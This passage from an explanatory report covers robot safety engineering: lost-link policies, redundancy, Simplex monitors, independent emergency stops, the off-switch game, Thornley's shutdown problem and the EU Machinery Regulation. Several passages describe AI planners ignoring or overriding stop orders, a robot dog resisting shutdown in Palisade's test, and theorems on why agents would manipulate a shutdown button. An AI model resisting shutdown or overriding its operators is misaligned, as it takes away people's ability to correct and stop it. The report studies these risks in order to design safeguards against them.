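On 30 November 2026 China's science ministry also issued ethical guidelines for developing intelligent robots. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they call for ways to intervene manually and transfer control, so that people can suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation. The summary mentions no stopping time or distance. More detailed rules may follow, since Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to 2028 that covers safety. In December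 the industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard, but the rules described in Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) cover emotional dependence, privacy and accountability, not how a robot should stop.

### When the link is lost

Designers have to decide in advance what a robot does when it loses contact with its operator. Each of the four common policies can go wrong.

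| Policy | Suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hover or stand still | Short gaps in open space | The battery runs out, or the robot blocks a road |
| Land or sit down | Clear ground | There are people or water below |
| Return | A clear route home and reliable positioning | The robot hits an obstacle or heads for the wrong place |
| Continue | A planned route that others know about | Nobody can correct a mistake in the plan |

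A robot can combine these responses. For instance, a drone that loses its link might hover for 10 seconds in case the link comes back, then fly home, and land early if its battery is too low for the trip.

The policy is a program and can fail. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds (1,430 kg), at Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that the operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter should have returned to base but veered north-west, towards Washington. It flew about 23 miles (37 km) and entered restricted airspace before an operator regained control by switching to another ground station.

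CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that the unmanned Navy helicopter was still about 40 miles from the capital. It flew at 2,000 feet and caused no reported conflicts with other aircraft, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*.

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter depart from its preprogrammed procedures, and it restricted further flights while it developed a correction. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action had contributed. The link failed first, and then the program meant to deal with that failure also failed. There is no sign of defiance, despite the headlines, because no order could reach the helicopter while the link was down.

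An independent geofence could have detected that the Fire Scout was off course, but what the geofence should have done next is less clear. Cutting the engine would have brought down a helicopter of more than a tonne, possibly on a house. Letting it fly on while the operators tried a second ground station turned out well, but they could not have known it would.

### The cost of false stops

Most lost signals are harmless, so a sensitive safeguard will often stop a robot needlessly. Suppose a controller sends 10 heartbeats a second and 5% of them go missing at random. A timeout of 0.5 seconds runs out only after five losses in a row, which happens about once in 94 hours. With a timeout of 0.3 seconds, three losses in a row stop the robot, which happens about four times an hour. At 1.5 metres per second, the shorter timeout stops the robot 0.3 metres sooner but causes 400 times as many false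 stops. Real losses tend to come in bursts, such as when a robot passes behind a steel door, so both estimates of the false-stop rate are probably too low.

Each false stop by a cart in an empty yard might take a minute of the guard's time, but a humanoid that cuts its power could fall. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping halfway through an action can create risks of its own. A robot that halts while lowering a load may leave it hanging over someone, and one that halts in a gateway may block an ambulance. People may also disable the safeguard if false stops are frequent, like the technician who switches off an annoying bumper switch.

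One way to reduce this problem is to respond in stages. The robot could start braking after 0.2 seconds without a heartbeat, and speed up again if one arrives before 0.5 seconds have passed. Otherwise, it would stop, cut its power and wait for a person to restart it. It would travel 1.425 metres after losing the signal instead of 1.875 metres, and most short gaps would slow it only slightly. This suits wheels better than legs, since a humanoid that brakes mid-step may lose its balance.

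Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing a robot by withdrawing its permission to operate at random points in its work and comparing its response with an approved stopping plan. For the patrol robot, this could mean cutting the heartbeat at 200 random moments, including on wet ground and in the gateway. Even if the robot stopped within the planned distance every time, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

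## Matching safeguards to causes

A second wheel counter would have detected the loose wire that sent the patrol robot out through the gate. It would not help if the map showed the gate in the wrong place, or if the robot's language model registered the guard's order and drove out anyway, because both counters would still give the same correct distance.

### Redundancy and shared failures

Redundancy means having more than one part that can do the same job. It works well against random faults, and engineers can calculate how well. Suppose a robot has two channels that can each stop it, and each fails one in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are fully independent, both channels fail together one time in a million.

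Two channels may share a battery, a damp enclosure or a technician who connected both of them wrongly. Let p be the chance that a channel fails on demand, and β the share of its failures that also disable the other channel. The chance that both fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If a tenth of the failures are shared, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The pair is therefore about 100 times less reliable than two independent channels. Adding a third channel hardly helps if the shared causes disable that one too:

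| Share of failures in common | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

When two channels share 10% of their failures, halving the shared failures makes the pair about twice as reliable, while adding a third channel improves reliability by less than 1%. Separate batteries and cables are therefore a better first purchase than a third channel.

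ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, has five performance levels, from a to e, that limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Level d allows between one dangerous failure in 1 million hours and one in 10 million. A failure is dangerous if it would stop the function from working when needed, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night accumulates 8.76 million hours a year, so at the weaker end of level d, its owner should expect about nine such failures a year. Each can go unnoticed until someone tests or needs the function.

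IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the highest. It rates functions that act only occasionally by their failures per demand. The pair with a tenth of its failures in common falls within the range for level 3. Two fully independent channels would fail less often than level 4 allows.

These targets apply to random hardware failures. A wrong wheel size in the program has no useful failure rate, because the overshoot it causes is not random. Both standards therefore deal with systematic faults mainly by prescribing how engineers specify, write, review and test a system.

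### Monitors with rules of their own

Identical channels all have the same mis-specification. If the requirements put the robot's turning point one metre beyond the gate, both computers will use that point, and so will two programs that separate teams wrote from those requirements. A check on the requirements needs rules from another source, and simple rules are easier to get right. For the patrol robot, somebody could survey the yard and program a monitor with only the yard's four corners and the rule that the robot must always be able to stop before the edge.

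A design called Simplex turns such a monitor into a safeguard. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller that may do little more than halt, and a monitor that selects which of the two is in control. Engineers first used Simplex to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems.

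*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the safe controller doesn't have to do the advanced controller's job. The patrol robot's backup only has to be able to brake. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

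The monitor has to hand over control while the backup can still succeed. Suppose it checks the patrol robot ten times a second. At 1 metre per second, the robot covers 0.1 metres before the next check and needs another 0.5 metres to brake, so the monitor must hand over when the edge is 0.6 metres away. The heartbeat geofence described earlier interfered with the robot's normal turning point because its half-second timeout meant it needed a full metre, but this monitor leaves 40 centimetres to spare.

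Moving vehicles and people make the calculation harder. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that calculates every position its own vehicle and the others could reach in the next moments. If its own vehicle's possible positions overlap with another's or include an obstacle, a collision-avoiding controller takes over.

Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the backup is safe, which rules out many controllers that work well in practice. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. The monitor tests each plan from the backup, and if a plan fails, the system keeps to the last one that passed. In one case study, the system provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks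 controlling them occasionally produced unsafe commands.

Handing control back is also difficult. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup controller in traditional Simplex keeps control permanently. One bad turn near the gate would end the night's patrol. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a monitor that returns control once the robot is safe and stable. That works for a brief disturbance such as a skid. But if the planner's route still leads through the gate, the robot will approach it, brake and approach it again until its battery runs down. Phan and colleagues retrain the advanced controller after it produces an unsafe command. A simpler policy would be to stop the robot and call a person after the third handover in an hour.

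Simplex requires designers to separate safe states from unsafe ones, which is easy when the limit is a fence and hard when it is a rule such as "keep confidential documents private". The model that photographed a confidential document for Andon Labs did not break any limit on location, speed or force. If the monitor relies on the planner's position estimate, errors in that estimate will also affect the monitor.

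The backup can be the wrong response, as pulling over was in the Cruise accident. A monitor that checked only the road ahead for obstacles could have found it clear and allowed the manoeuvre.

### A stop that the planner cannot change

A relay that failed in 1 of 1,000 tests will probably fail about as often next month, because vibration and heat do not depend on what the relay is for. An intruder can choose when to attack and target the weakest part. A defiant planner overrides an order when the order conflicts with its task, which may be when stopping matters most. A test can measure how often this happens only under the conditions tested. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, rewording the instructions changed the result.

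Such failures can also affect a whole fleet at once. Suppose the owner of 1,000 robots orders all of them to stop. If each robot has a relay that fails independently on 1 in 1,000 demands, about one robot will keep going. If the order is instead text that a language model interprets, and the model gives it too little weight in that situation, all 1,000 may keep going because they run the same model.

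An emergency stop should therefore not depend on the planner's agreement. Four principles follow:

- The stop acts directly on motor power, or on a simple controller beside the motors, without passing through the planner's computer.
- The planner has no means of changing the stop's software, settings or timing.
- Anyone nearby can stop the robot, but only an authorised person can restart it.
- The stop has its own power supply, and staff test it regularly.

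Such a stop would have halted Palisade's robot dog regardless of what the language model did about its shutdown. The second principle also rules out delay. Letting a robot finish its current action may be sensible when its task changes, but not in an emergency. The third principle lets a prankster halt the robot, which is usually an acceptable nuisance where standing still is safe.

These principles also help against ordinary faults, since a frozen planner cannot block the stop. They are harder to apply to a humanoid, which needs working software to sit down safely. Its stop would need a separate crouching controller with its own tilt sensor, which would still depend on the same leg motors as the main controller. Someone or something also has to trigger the stop, so a robot that works at night needs a monitor that can do so.

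### The off-switch game

A different approach is to give the robot no reason to resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the patrol robot is deciding whether to go outside to recharge. The trip is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, perhaps because a delivery lorry is due. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

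- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to an owner who always judges correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the owner stops only the bad trips.

The robot gains 4 points by letting the owner control the switch, equal to the expected loss that the owner's veto avoids. The gain depends on the owner knowing something the robot does not. The robot would gain nothing by waiting for lightning that was as likely to stop a good trip as a bad one.

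One objection to deferring to people is that they make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, while *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of error. The simplest is an error rate e that is the same for good and bad trips. Deferring is then worth 8 − 12e, so it beats acting only if the owner is wrong less than a third of the time.

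Overconfidence makes the robot much less tolerant of mistakes. The table compares a robot that puts the chance of a good trip at 80% with one that puts it at 99%:

| | Value as estimated by a robot 80% sure | Value as estimated by a robot 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| Deferring, owner never wrong | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Deferring, owner wrong 5% of the time | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Deferring, owner wrong 40% of the time | 3.2 | 5.9 |

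The robot that is 99% sure of a good trip stops deferring to its owner once it expects the owner to be wrong more than about 2% of the time. If the true chance of a good trip is 80% and the owner errs 5% of the time, the robot loses 3.4 points per decision, by its own measure of success, by not deferring. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's more general result that a robot with wrong starting assumptions about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework.

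A robot that is completely certain about what a person wants has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, with an imperfectly rational person, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. They also acknowledge that a robot with another way to learn what the person wants might disable the switch first, find out, and then decide for itself.

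The game shows what would give a robot a reason to accept a stop, but not how to train one to reason this way.

### The shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems in the paper show why this is hard.

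According to the first, if six conditions hold, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause that. The conditions include that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't care about tampering in itself.

The second suggests that a useful agent will often have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that prefers to discover more facts. Its life may be short or long, and in either it may discover from 0 to 5 facts, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a short life with 4 facts to that same long life. It can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. In those cases, it has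 a reason to influence the button.

The third theorem implies that more patient agents will sacrifice more now to control the button later. This is a problem because patience also helps make agents useful.

Training the agent to dislike tampering would break one of the first theorem's conditions. Thornley doubts that this would suffice, because nobody could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough. A more promising option is to break the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. An agent that is indifferent between two lives will prefer whichever one gains an extra fact. An agent with what Thornley calls a preferential gap may still have no preference after that improvement, so it may have no reason to give anything up to control the button. Thornley was still exploring this idea in 2024.

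Current language models may be too inconsistent for the theorems to apply exactly, but inconsistency is not a dependable safeguard. Better incentives also don't help when a part is broken, so even a robot with every reason to accept a stop needs working brakes.

### What European law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), turns some of these principles into legal requirements. It applies from 20 January 2027, a date confirmed by EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) and *Webinar*, an announcement by the Swedish research institute RISE. Some older guides give 14 January, the date in the original text before it was corrected in July 2023.

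The regulation has three special requirements for the control systems of machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- They must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- They must allow recording of data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and manufacturers must ensure that the data is kept for a year.
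- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.

The first requirement covers two of the bounds used here, task and place, and applies regardless of why the robot leaves them. The second covers only software that performs a safety function, so it might not cover a planner's decision to ignore a guard. The records also serve only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies with the regulation. An accident investigator or an injured person would need another legal basis for obtaining them, such as the disclosure rules of the Product Liability Directive.

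Other rules apply to all machinery within the regulation's scope. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command, and a failed wireless link must not create a hazard. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, although a machine does not need one if having one would not reduce the risk. The regulation excludes motor vehicles and most aircraft, so it will not cover self-driving cars or many drones.

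The regulation does not define "self-evolving". *Self evolving behaviour in machinery*, by the certification company Intertek, argues that even a model whose settings are fixed after training may count if it adapts its responses to new inputs. A narrower reading would include only machines that keep learning after they are sold. The wording gives this reading some support, since it requires manufacturers to assess hazards that could arise from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour. Under the narrower reading, a patrol robot with a fixed language model would be exempt from the three special requirements but still subject to the general rules on stopping.

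Official guidance may eventually settle this. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission had published only four chapters of this guidance by November 2026, and the chapters on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were unfinished.

In July 2026 the European Union also moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose requirements for high-risk AI apply directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the wait a "two-year limbo". Its example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and keeps no record that could explain why. The concern about records is fair, but the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products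 also start on 2 August 2028, so machinery will fall behind them only if the Commission misses its deadline.

### Whether to assume the worst cause

One view is that designers should assume the worst cause, which is a robot or intruder working against the safeguards. The best argument for it is that a stop that the planner cannot change also works when the planner has crashed or has a bad rule.

The extra cost can be small. Suppose a separate stop adds €500 to the price of each robot, and a runaway that nobody can stop does €1 million of harm on average. The stop pays for itself if it prevents one such runaway for every 2,000 robots over their working lives. Frozen software and lost links alone might cause that many, in which case the stop would also protect against defiance at no extra cost.

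Designing every safeguard on the assumption of deception is very expensive. If a person had to spend 30 seconds confirming each order, a robot that receives 200 orders a day would take up 100 minutes of staff time daily, and a fleet of 1,000 would need more than 200 full-time staff. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone the regulation's cybersecurity rules, citing major cost increases and missing standards. Manufacturers have an interest in stressing such costs, but the rules require them to plan for an adversary. Without a standard to follow, a small firm may struggle to know when it has done enough.

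Planning for the worst cause can also make a more common one more dangerous. For example, if a false alarm of disobedience cuts a humanoid's power, the robot can fall on someone.

Designers can reasonably plan for the worst case in the stop, the speed limit and the boundary, the few parts that have to work whatever the cause. They can use ordinary failure rates and testing for the rest. The regulation also sets a limit, requiring control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable" malicious attempts rather than every conceivable one.

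It also requires manufacturers to remove or reduce hazards through design before adding protective devices. For a mobile robot, this can mean making it lighter and slower. A 10 kg cart with a motor that cannot exceed 0.5 metres per second on level ground has about 1.25 joules of kinetic energy at that speed. That is about a sixtieth of the energy of a 66 kg humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second. No order, bug or change of goal can make the cart's motor drive it faster, though it could still trip someone or roll into a road.
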